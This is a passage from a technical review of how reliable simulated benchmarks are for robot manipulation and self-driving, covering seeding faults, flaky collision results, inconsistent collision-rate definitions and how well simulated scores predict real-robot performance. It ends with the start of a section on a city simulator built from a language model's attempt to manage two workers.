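LIBERO stores 50 starting states for each of its 40 tasks. Zhou and colleagues loaded all 2,000 and found that 650 place objects inside the floor or a table. These include every state in the Object suite and in three of the ten longer tasks. The states for a scene differ only in the objects' horizontal positions, so one height error affects all of them.

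In one starting state, a bottle of salad dressing is 37.7 mm inside the floor, a milk carton 34.8 mm and a can of alphabet soup 23.6 mm. MuJoCo pushes them out within 10 ms, and the bottle leaves at 1.38 m/s, fast enough to rise about 10 cm and stay in the air for 0.28 seconds. All three objects land within 0.3 seconds, before the policy starts acting at 0.75 seconds.

Starting an episode with embedded objects appears to have little effect on success. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the 130 episodes that began with embedded objects and in 94.8% of the other 270. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison could miss a small effect. But the objects had stopped moving before the policy received control, so they couldn't disturb its first movements.

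Safety scores could be more sensitive, but this is an inference, since Zhou and colleagues did not measure safety on these states. As with SafeLIBERO's obstacles, the effect depends on when the movement rule stores the starting positions. The bottle moves almost 4 cm before the policy acts, so if the rule stores positions as soon as the scene loads, every policy would receive a violation in every episode that used the state. Hickok avoids this by measuring movement from where the objects rest at the start of the episode.

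A force limit is less likely to be affected. Accelerating a 50 g bottle to 1.38 m/s in 10 ms requires an average net force of about 7 N, far below SafeVLA-Bench's limit of 200 N. An embedded object could explain the 12 LIBERO episodes that began above that limit only if it were heavier or left the surface much more abruptly than this bottle.

### What a seed does not control

Researchers use seeds to test competing methods under the same conditions. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), for example, uses one schedule of seeds for all its methods so that object positions, motion and lighting are the same for each. This works only if the seed controls every condition that varies.

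In several benchmarks, the random seed doesn't control all of the randomness. RoboTwin's seed doesn't control the wording of the instruction, and VLABench doesn't pass the seed to the program that generates its scenes. LIBERO-Plus can shuffle its tasks before it sets the seed, so two runs with identical settings can go through the tasks in different orders. Zhou and colleagues found that LIBERO itself places fixtures using random numbers that the seed doesn't control.

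A scene can also depend on the episodes that ran before it. RoboTwin adjusts the boundaries of the area where it scatters clutter and carries the adjusted values into the next episode, so the changes add up. If each episode shifted a boundary by 1 mm, the boundary would be 10 cm out of place after 100 episodes. Splitting an evaluation between two computers would then produce different scenes, because each would have run fewer episodes. Because the arm can hit clutter, this drift could change the collision rate as well as the success rate.

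RoboCasa can give two runs different scenes for the same trial number even when both start from the same seed. This can happen when all episodes draw from one sequence of random numbers. If one run uses an extra number while setting up an early scene, every later scene changes. Chen and colleagues fixed the problem by setting a separate seed before each episode.

Software versions can affect success rates as much as seeds do. LIBERO doesn't fix the version of MuJoCo that renders its images. On a task where the robot picks up a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 62% of episodes with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2. Changing only the simulator version therefore made a 26-point difference, which is larger than most of the gaps between methods in this audit.

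Saving the scene can avoid these problems only if the saved file includes the checker's targets. In some RoboCasa tasks, loading a saved state returns the robot and objects to their old positions, but the checker keeps the targets of a newly generated scene. Suppose a state is saved after a robot has put a cup on the left-hand counter, as instructed. If the new scene's target is the right-hand counter, the checker will reject the same arrangement it accepted before.

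### When reruns disagree

These faults make published results hard to reproduce, though they are not the only cause. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) repeated a published evaluation on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities, using the official model, seeds and installation script. On three tasks, the new and published results differed by more than 27%. On another task, the published score was 0 and the new one was 0.1. The paper suggests that small, uncontrolled changes in lighting, shadows and object appearance were responsible, but does not isolate the cause.

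Zhou and colleagues ran the LingBot-VA policy twice on 40 RoboTwin tasks. The two passes shared 675 seeds and had the same outcome on 629 (93%). Agreement was much lower on Place Can Basket, where 15 of 37 seeds succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, and the two passes over the 40 tasks also used different versions of RoboTwin, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from seeding faults.

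RoboTwin's scripted demonstration can pass on a seed in one run and fail on it in the next, so two evaluations may score different lists of seeds.

Papers can also mean different things by "seed". *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs its whole evaluation three times, with seeds 1, 7 and 42. Each seed controls the simulator's resets, the order of the tasks and any random choices by the policy. The paper states explicitly that these seeds are neither episode numbers nor training seeds.

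Benchmarks can control starting states well. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark that tests robots' memory, publishes its starting seed and fixes the number of episodes at 50 per task. Its simulator is deterministic for a given seed, so another laboratory can reproduce exactly the same starting states.

### A paired comparison with mismatched scenes

Suppose researchers test policies A and B on the same 100 scenes. The policies usually get the same result, because some scenes are easy for both and others are too hard for both. In this invented example, the middle column shows the results. The right-hand column shows what the researchers could expect if a seeding fault gave B a different random set of scenes and they still matched the results by trial number.

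| Result | Same scenes | Different scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 60 | 42 |
| Only A succeeds | 9 | 27 |
| Only B succeeds | 1 | 19 |
| Both fail | 30 | 12 |

A succeeds in 69 episodes and B in 61 in both columns, but the strength of the evidence differs. A paired test uses only the trials where the policies disagree and compares A's share of wins with the 50% expected by chance. With the same scenes, A wins 9 of these 10 trials. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the researchers have reasonable evidence that A is better.

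With different scenes, A wins 27 of the 46 disagreements, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. Most of the disagreements now arise because one policy had an easy scene and the other a hard one. The comparison doesn't systematically favour either policy, but it has lost most of its power to detect a real difference.

A fault that makes scenes steadily harder is worse, because it makes identical policies appear to differ. Suppose two identical policies, A and B, would each succeed in 70% of normal scenes, and B runs after A in the same process. If drifting clutter has made a fifth of B's scenes impossible, and those scenes are otherwise typical, B's expected success rate is 0.8 × 70% = 56%. Running more episodes under the same conditions would make the 14-point gap look more certain. Running B first would make A score lower instead, and giving each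 episode a fresh copy of the clutter boundaries would remove the gap.

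## Collision results that change between runs in driving simulators

In some driving simulators, a car can crash in one run and finish safely in the next even when the scene, the seed and the driving software stay the same. A collision rate based on one run per scenario therefore depends partly on chance. It also depends on how the benchmark defines a collision and whether it counts crashes that a careful driver could not have prevented.

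### Why identical scenarios end differently

A driving simulator draws camera images, calculates physics and controls the background traffic, often in parallel. If nothing fixes the order of these jobs, the car may read its sensors before the vehicle ahead moves in one run and after it moves in the next. Many simulators have a stepped mode that runs the jobs in a set order, but Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin note in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) that faulty code can still introduce variation.

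Results can differ between runs when code relies on the computer's clock instead of simulated time. Suppose the code updates a background car every tenth of a second of real time. A computer that needs 2 seconds to simulate one second of driving updates the car 20 times per simulated second, and a computer that needs 10 seconds updates it 100 times. The car may follow a different path on each machine.

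The order of additions can also change the result, because computers round after each one. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, since the format can store only every eighth whole number at that size. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself before adding 1 gives 1. If parallel jobs finish in a different order, the simulator may add the same forces in a different order and calculate slightly different positions.

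In traffic, these tiny differences can lead to different outcomes. A car that is a few centimetres further ahead at a junction may go first instead of waiting, which changes what the vehicles around it react to. Osikowicz and colleagues cite earlier tests of CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, in which vehicles' paths differed by centimetres between runs. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4, a game engine, and games generally need fast graphics more than exact repeatability.

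### How many scenarios are flaky

A scenario is flaky if its verdict changes between reruns when nothing has been altered. To measure how common this is, Osikowicz and colleagues split the 25 routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. The driver was TransFuser++, a neural network that steers using a camera, a laser scanner and a speedometer. Its weights were fixed and the researchers could control its randomness, so they attributed any variation to the simulator.

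One study counted violations of eight safety rules and called a scenario potentially flaky if any count changed between runs. This happened in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%), and 12 of those had three or more different outcomes. Under this definition, a scenario with one collision in the first run and two in the second is potentially flaky, although the car fails both times. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail is therefore probably smaller.

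Route timeouts and collisions with other vehicles varied most between runs. In one scenario, the car met a red car at a four-way junction. Depending on the run, it passed safely, hit the red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

In all ten runs of the flakiest scenario, the car behaved the same way, driving through a street barrier because of a bug. CARLA's collision sensor still recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions, so the variation came from the measurement and not from the driving. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect a known defect that lets the sensor report several collisions in one frame.

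Tests on MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, found no flaky scenarios. At first, MetaDrive did not reset properly between scenarios, but an explicit reset before each run solved the problem.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2026 follow-up by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, used a newer version of CARLA and 220 scenarios from Bench2Drive. Each scenario covers about 150 metres and contains one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars.

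| Simulator | Scenarios | Runs of each | Flaky scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 0.9.10.1 | 128 | 10 | 40 (31.3%) |
| CARLA 0.9.15 | 220 | 10 | 96 (43.6%) |
| MetaDrive, first study | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| MetaDrive, follow-up | 1,000 | 10 | 3 (0.3%) |

The scenarios and safety rules also changed between the CARLA versions, so the higher share in the newer one doesn't show that the simulator got worse. MetaDrive's scenarios have no pedestrians or cyclists, and a different neural network drives the car, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference between MetaDrive and CARLA.

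### When the runs start to differ

For the follow-up, Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the full record of each run. A record alternates between what the sensors measured and what the driving software did, with 20 of each per second. They calculated the similarity of two records as

S = Π (1 + cos θₖ) / 2

where θₖ is the angle between the two runs' lists of numbers at position k. Each factor is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and S is the product of all the factors so far.

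In CARLA, S fell below 0.1 on average after 12 seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 0.954 after two minutes. Small differences between runs are enough to produce the low CARLA value, because S over 12 seconds is a product of 480 factors, and a similarity of 99.5% at each position brings it below 0.1. All 220 CARLA scenarios differed somewhat between runs, but 124 of them had the same violations in all ten runs.

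In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the records began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings, about a tenth of a second into the drive. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the way CARLA sets up a scenario is the main cause. MetaDrive's runs differed in only 71 of 1,500 scenarios, and in 58 of those the difference appeared in the first two sets of readings. The driving software caused the first difference in nine.

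This evidence shows when the runs start to differ but does not identify the faulty code. The first difference may be harmless, such as a few pixels in a camera image, and something else may cause the crash later. Repairing the set-up and repeating the test would show how much of the flakiness the set-up caused.

In one run of a motorway scenario, a car in the next lane accelerates past the test car and cuts in, causing a severe crash that ends the drive. In another run of the same scenario, that car is still behind the test car when it changes lanes. It hits the test car more gently, and the test car recovers and finishes the route.

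### What a single run can establish

Suppose a car collides in 3 of 10 reruns of a scenario, and its true collision rate there is 30%. The chance that two single runs disagree is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Two laboratories that test the same car once each would therefore get opposite results 42% of the time. If they tested different cars, they could easily mistake this disagreement for a difference in safety. Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for 3 collisions in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%.

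A larger benchmark averages out some of this random variation. If 96 of 220 scenarios each had an independent 30% chance of a collision and the other 124 never varied, two complete passes with the same car would differ by up to about 12 collisions, or almost 6 percentage points, in 95% of cases. A gap smaller than that between two different cars could easily be noise.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend four steps: acknowledge, prepare, check and respond. Researchers should accept that the simulator's results may vary between runs and allow time for reruns. They should use the simulator's latest release, run any repeatability tests that come with it, and keep the settings from those tests in their own experiment. Before the main experiment, they should run at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. If the results vary, they should ideally repeat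 every scenario in the main experiment and compare the results with a statistical test.

Ten reruns will produce at least one collision 97% of the time in a scenario with a 30% collision rate, but only 40% of the time in one with a 5% rate. Rerunning therefore works best for scenarios whose results vary most. Detecting rare crashes takes many more runs, and these crashes matter most for a car that is already fairly safe.

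Flakiness also affects programs that search for dangerous scenarios. These programs use each result to decide what to try next, so a run that avoids a collision by chance can steer the search away from a real weakness.

### Different collision rates from the same recordings

A collision rate can also change even when the driving stays the same. nuScenes is a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes that researchers use to test planners, the programs that choose a car's path. The planner receives a recorded moment and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The benchmark then checks whether a car on that path would have overlapped the recorded positions of other road users.

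*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lists four differences in how papers calculate "collision rate" on nuScenes. The papers average over time differently, leave out different objects, skip different frames and use grids of different resolution to detect overlaps.

Averaging alone can change the measured collision rate considerably. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) found that the code for two planners, ST-P3 and VAD, calculates scores differently from the code for a third, UniAD. One method averages the half-second readings up to a given time, and the other takes only the last reading. If 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.8% of paths overlap an object at successive half-seconds, the collision rate at two seconds is 0.35% by the first method and 0.8% by the second.

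Early code divided the road into a grid of 0.5-metre squares and marked a whole square as occupied if any part of an object was in it. If a pole 10 cm wide stood at one edge of a square, the code could falsely record a collision when a car passed 30 cm from the pole.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested this collision check on the paths that the human drivers had driven. The drivers had hit nothing, but the check counted about 2% of their paths in the validation set as collisions. With grid squares of 0.6 metres, the share rose to 3.0%. With squares of 0.1 metres, the check correctly found no collision in the paper's illustrated example.

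This is an implementation defect, because the check was meant to test whether two vehicles' outlines overlap, but it tested whether they shared a square. The errors were also large compared with the differences researchers cared about. Zhai and colleagues point out that a gap between collision rates of 0.19% and 0.14% represents only two or three of 4,819 samples. False collisions at a rate of 2% would affect about 96.

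Later work replaced the coarse grid. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.1-metre squares and scored every planner with the same code. *SparseDrive* (2024) compared the outlines directly and estimated the car's heading from the path.

With the common code, VAD's average collision rate was 0.33%, compared with the 0.14% that Zhai and colleagues quoted from VAD's own paper. Its average distance from the human driver's path was 0.37 metres in both sets of results. A finer grid should remove false collisions, so the increase presumably comes from other differences, such as how the results were averaged or which frames were used.

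Li and colleagues also measured how often a path touched the edge of the road, because the usual collision rate does not count this. The table gives three-second averages in percent. The first two planners receive camera images and the car's own speed, while the other two receive no information about the road.

| Planner | Collisions with road users | Contact with the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with speed supplied to its planning stage | 0.37 | 1.59 |
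| VAD | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP, which uses the car's own motion and a turn command | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 1.08 | 8.62 |

Ego-MLP has the same collision rate as UniAD, although it uses no camera input. This is possible because almost three quarters of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. The road-edge measure distinguishes the two models, but it also gives false alarms because cars can legitimately drive over some of the marked edges.

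The older collision rate was still in use in 2026. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows paths that cross the road boundary but still count as collision-free, and adds its own boundary measure. It reports that VAD touches the boundary in 2.85% of cases at three seconds, while Li and colleagues found just over 5%. The two papers may have tested different versions of VAD, but their measures also differ, so boundary measures have some of the same problems as the collision rate.

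NAVSIM, a benchmark introduced by Dauner and colleagues, standardises the calculation and runs it on a shared test server. It simulates the car for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. They can't brake for the car, so NAVSIM counts only collisions that are the car's fault. These include hitting a stationary object, hitting anything with the front of the car, and side impacts in an intersection or while the car is across several lanes. If the car slows down and a recorded vehicle hits it from behind, the planner loses no points.

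Dauner and colleagues also remove frames in which the human driver scores below 80 out of 100. They found that many of these low scores came from wrongly labelled objects that made the human appear to crash.

### Collisions that careful braking cannot prevent

NAVSIM assigns fault mainly by where the vehicles touch. Tran, Riviere and colleagues instead ask whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash (*Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). They cover two situations, in which an oncoming car either makes a U-turn across the road or swerves around an obstacle into the test car's lane.

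The careful driver comes from a safety standard by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. After noticing the danger, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s². At 20 km/h, the car travels 6.4 metres before the brakes act and needs about 10 metres in total to stop. At 40 km/h, it needs about 24 metres.

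Tran and colleagues simulate this careful driver in each scenario and call a collision avoidable if the driver prevents it by braking. In one U-turn scenario, the test car travels at 20 km/h and the oncoming car at 10 km/h. The driver crashes if the U-turn starts when the cars are 15 metres apart, but avoids the crash if it starts at 16 metres.

An unavoidable collision should not count against the driving system, because it is weak evidence of how well the system drives. If a car swerves into the lane 5 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, even a careful driver hits it before the brakes act. A benchmark with many such scenarios would give every system a high collision rate and make good and bad systems look alike. Infeasible obstacle tasks similarly lower the success rates of all robot arms and hide the differences between them.

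Whether a collision is labelled unavoidable depends on the benchmark's reference driver, which never steers and reacts at human speed. A computer might avoid some of the collisions labelled unavoidable. A system can also reduce the harm in a crash it can't prevent by hitting the other car more slowly. It is fair to leave these crashes out of the collision rate, but a separate measure of impact speed would still be useful.

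Tran and colleagues tested Autoware, open-source driving software that runs in some commercial taxis and buses, and six neural networks running in CARLA. They used scenarios in which a collision was barely avoidable. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision. Each scenario had at least one run without a collision, which supports the claim that the collisions were avoidable.

A safety shield reduced Autoware's collisions in the swerve scenarios from 44 to 3 in 72 runs by braking hard when the estimated time to a collision fell below two seconds. No system did best in every scenario. LAV, one of the neural networks, avoided every collision in its 18 swerve runs but crashed in all six U-turn runs in which it drove one lane further from the oncoming traffic.

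The researchers ran each system three times in each scenario, and here too some results were flaky. In 11 of the 142 system-scenario pairs, the system crashed in some runs but not others. Some successful runs only narrowly avoided a crash. In one swerve run, Autoware came within 0.01 seconds of a collision, or about 11 cm at the two cars' starting speeds. Variations of a few centimetres between runs could turn such a success into a crash.

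### Lane-keeping and human judgements of safety

Some driving tests check only whether the car stays in its lane, which avoids having to define a collision. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with the judgements of 50 people. They watched simulated drives in CARLA and BeamNG.tech, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rated the drives' safety from 1 to 5.

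People generally agreed with the rule, rating drives that passed as safer than drives that failed. Obstacles significantly lowered safety ratings for failed drives but had no significant effect on ratings for drives that passed. The headset made no significant difference either.

The rule can still pass obviously dangerous driving. In one of the paper's examples, a car runs a red light while staying in its lane. In another, it ignores a speed bump and approaches solid posts at 50 km/h. These are design limitations, because the code correctly reports that the car kept to its lane but doesn't check for other dangers.

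Human ratings have limits as a replacement. Participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, even though the software still steered and some of the drives ended in crashes. This feeling may have been partly justified, since they could slow down before a hazard, but some of it may have come simply from being in control. Participants also rated only two test routes, one with obstacles and one without, so the agreement the study found may not extend to busier traffic.

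## How well simulated scores predict real performance

If a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated episodes, some readers may expect it to succeed in about 90% of attempts on a physical robot. More cautious readers may expect only that it would do better than a policy that scored 80%. Others may expect the real robot to fail in the same ways, for example by dropping cups rather than hitting vases.

A claim that simulated scores predict real performance may concern absolute rates, rankings or kinds of failure, and evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. A reliable ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a policy, but not for a factory manager deciding whether a robot is dependable enough to install.

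Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, aim mainly to rank policies correctly. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot set-ups, to test policies trained on real data. They replay recorded motions in the simulator and adjust the arm's stiffness and damping until the gripper follows nearly the same path as the real one. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, but don't try to copy each scene exactly. Over about 1,500 episodes, they report a strong correlation between simulated and real success. They also found that policies reacted similarly in both settings when conditions differed from the training data, which is some evidence about whether simulated failures resemble real ones.

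A later paper, *AutoEval* (2025), introduces a system that runs trials on a real robot arm without human supervision. In a sink scene from SIMPLER and a new drawer scene, the system's results agreed better with human-run tests than SIMPLER's did. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the system, but the result is plausible because trials on a real arm avoid errors in simulated images and physics.

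### Measuring agreement

Let xᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and yᵢ its simulated success rate, with averages x̄ and ȳ over N policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the rates and compares only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a policy's rank in simulation and its rank in reality, and there are no ties, then

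ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for perfect disagreement. In this invented example, the simulator ranks four policies correctly but gets every absolute rate wrong.

| Policy | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 98 |
| B | 50 | 96 |
| C | 30 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 60 |

The rank correlation is 1, but the simulated success rates are 46 percentage points too high on average. A buyer who required a 90% success rate in simulation would accept A, B and C, whose real rates are all far below that. The Pearson correlation is 0.88 rather than 1 because the simulated rates bunch together near the top.

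Now suppose the simulator gives A 96% and B 98%, which reverses their order. The rank correlation falls to 0.8. It would fall by the same amount if A's real rate were 51%, even though confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by the real difference between the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

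V(i, j) is |xᵢ − xⱼ| if simulation and reality rank policies i and j differently, and 0 otherwise. Simulation reverses the order of A and B, so the largest violation is 0.20 for each of them and 0 for C and D. The MMRV is the mean of these four values, 0.40/4 = 0.10. If A's real rate were 51%, the MMRV would be 0.005.

Later studies combine these measures because each has a weakness. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports MMRV alongside Pearson correlation because a good linear fit doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

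Pooling tasks can also produce a high correlation simply because simulated scores are higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well robots learn from human demonstrations, pools tasks in this way, calculating its correlations over 16 method-task pairs. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of real attempts at an easy task, and in 20% and 10% at a hard one. If the simulator swaps the policies' scores on both tasks, the Pearson correlation across the four policy-task pairs is still 0.96. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV by task, which would reveal the error.

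A simulator that adds 20 points to every score still has perfect values on all three measures. The measures also don't depend on how the policies fail.

### Five models before and after an engine repair

Repairing RoboTwin's physics engine removed false contacts that threw objects out of containers. Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the repair made the benchmark's ranking of models more realistic. They ran five models on the five container tasks in the original and repaired engines, with 20 episodes per task. For the real tests, they trained each model further on 100 demonstrations per task with a two-armed Piper-X robot, then ran each model ten times on each of three tasks: stacking bowls, stacking blocks and placing objects in a basket.

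The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 80 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 77 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 70 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 67 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 33 |

HyVLA ranked first in the released engine but fourth on the real robot. It also ranked fourth in the repaired engine, and the full ranking there matched the real one except for a tie at the top. Zhou and colleagues report that the repair raised the rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.40 to 0.97. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), calculated from their counts, fell from 0.08 to 0.007.

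The improvement looks much smaller on the Pearson correlation, which rises from 0.94 to 0.99. The correlation was already high before the repair because StarVLA was far behind the other models in every test. The repair mostly changed the order of the other four, which are hard to tell apart. On the robot, LingBot-VA succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts (95% confidence interval 63% to 90%) and HyVLA in 20 of 30 (49% to 81%). If the four models were equally good, their real order would agree with the repaired engine's by chance about one time in 12.

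The match also depends on which HyVLA result the comparison uses. HyVLA succeeded in 96.7% of the larger sample of 300 episodes in the repaired engine. Using that result would rank it above LingBot-VLA and lower the rank correlation to about 0.87. The simulated and real tests also used different tasks and differently trained copies of each model. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the repair removed false contacts than that it made the ranking realistic.

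The repair widened the average gap between simulated and real success rates. Across the five models, simulated rates were on average 16 points above real ones in the released engine and 26 points above in the repaired one. Some of this gap may come from the difference in tasks. A simulator can also be too easy in some ways and too hard in others, so removing a source of false failures can make its scores less realistic overall.

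### Eight models on RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows a broader comparison because it includes 18 real tasks as well as 42 simulated ones, with a shared software interface that lets researchers run the same policy on both. It standardises the real robots, lighting and scene-reset procedure, and other laboratories can test their policies remotely. The simulated robot has two ARX X5 arms, while the real tasks use three types of robot.

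Zhou and colleagues ran eight models on the seven tasks that exist both in simulation and in the real world, with 360 simulated episodes per model. They took the real results from RoboDojo's public leaderboard. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| InternW0 | 39.7 | 31.7 |
| OpenWAM | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| π0.5 | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
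| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| X-VLA | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| π0 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The rank correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.81. With only eight models, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.97, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. The simulator ranked the three best models correctly, and the ranking errors were all among the weaker ones. The real scores of wrongly ordered pairs differ by at most 5.5 points, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is only about 0.02.

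The absolute rates are less reliable. X-VLA succeeded almost five times as often in simulation as in reality, while InternVLA-A1 succeeded less than a third as often. Differences between the simulated and real task sets may explain part of this. Every real rate in the table is a multiple of 1/180, which is consistent with ten attempts at each of the 18 real tasks. If the rates were calculated that way, the real averages include eleven tasks that the simulated averages do not.

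On RoboDojo, removing episodes with simulator artefacts left the rank correlation between simulated and real scores at 0.81, because the correction was too small to change the order of the models. The correction raised X-VLA's simulated success rate from 15.8% to 16.7%, further from its real rate of 3.3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that artefacts don't explain the benchmark's gap between simulation and reality. By contrast, Kadian and colleagues found that turning off sliding in Habitat greatly raised the correlation.

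The agreement also varied with the type of real robot. The rank correlation between simulated success and the leaderboard's score was 0.69 for the ARX X5, 0.81 for the Piper and 0.55 for the Piper X. The Piper had the highest correlation, although the arm in the simulator was the ARX X5. These differences may be due to chance, because the interval for a correlation of 0.55 among eight models extends below zero.

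### Why there is less evidence about safety

None of these comparisons correlates simulated collision rates or contact forces with real ones. A simulator could rank policies correctly by success rate but wrongly by safety, because a policy can complete a task whether it touches objects gently or hits them hard.

Testing how well simulated scores predict real performance would take many real trials. Researchers would need about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Zhou and colleagues ran 30 real trials per model.

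Real robots also lack some measurements that a simulator provides. Fan and colleagues examined how a physical robot could obtain the nine readings that SafeVLA-Bench's rules need. A standard arm can supply three: whether the gripper is holding something, the torque at each joint, and whether the arm is touching itself. Five others, including all the contact forces, require calibration and sometimes extra equipment such as a wrist force sensor. The ninth, how far an uninvolved object has moved, requires external tracking, for example with cameras. Sensors on the robot cannot measure a collision between two other objects, such as a bottle falling against a glass.

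### Smoother in simulation, rougher on the robot

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is easier to compare because it can be calculated from the robot's joint data. Chen and colleagues measured jerk for the π0.5 policy and two faster approximations of it on RoboTwin's Pick Dual Bottles task and on Mobile ALOHA, a physical two-armed robot. The table gives average jerk as a multiple of π0.5's.

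| Version | Policy output, in simulation | Executed motion, in simulation | Executed motion, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DP-Cache-Slow | 1.45 | 0.94 | 1.35 |
| ProbeFlow | 2.16 | 0.92 | 1.43 |

The three versions ranked in the opposite order on the real robot from their order in simulation. Besides the simulator's re-timing of each path, Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in control frequency and motor control may be responsible.

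Ranking the three versions of the policy by the jerk in their output, before the simulator smooths it, gives the same order as ranking them on the real robot. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend this measure as an additional criterion. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes from three versions on one task, and two random orderings of three items match one time in six. The paper also doesn't give the number of episodes or a margin of error for this comparison.

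They also propose a score that combines smoothness with success. For each starting scene, they rank the four versions in their audit by output jerk. A successful episode earns 1, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 points, from smoothest to roughest, and a failure earns none. On the Scan Object task, ProbeFlow's success rate of 36% becomes a score of 14.4, while π0.5 stays at 31. ProbeFlow's score is exactly 40% of its success rate, so it must have had the roughest output in every successful episode. However, the score doesn't reflect how much rougher one version is than another, so a barely noticeable difference lowers it as much as a dangerous one.

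### A pilot on a physical arm

Fan and colleagues tested whether unsafe successes also happen outside simulation. They trained SmolVLA, a VLA, on 200 demonstrations with an SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints and a gripper. In each of four tasks, the robot had to pick up a particular package and put it in a box, with other household objects on the table. They ran each task ten times.

The arm had no force sensors, so the researchers could apply only two of SafeVLA-Bench's eight families of rules. One researcher watched each video and judged whether an object not involved in the task had visibly moved, and whether the package had slipped or fallen before the intended release.

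The robot completed the task in 26 of 40 attempts, and four of those successes were unsafe (15%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 34%). In all four, the package slipped or fell early but still ended up in the box. An uninvolved object also moved in one of these four attempts and in four failed ones.

The pilot confirms that a real robot can complete a task unsafely, but it doesn't test whether simulated safety rates are accurate, because the simulated and real tasks were different. The kinds of failure also seemed to differ. Packages slipped in 6 of the 28 attempts in which the real robot lifted one, while SafeVLA-Bench's slip rule recorded no violations in simulation. The rule probably misses some slips, so simulator physics may not be the only cause of this difference. The pilot also could not check for excessive force, a common violation in simulation.

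### Memphis, a simulated city without physics

Simulators for software agents can misrepresent reality even when they don't model physical contacts or masses. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) built such a simulator from a real attempt at a task. For that attempt, in October 2026, they had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to produce as many USB desk lamps as it could. It produced two, mainly because it bought only one of the five stands in a shop and never obtained more.

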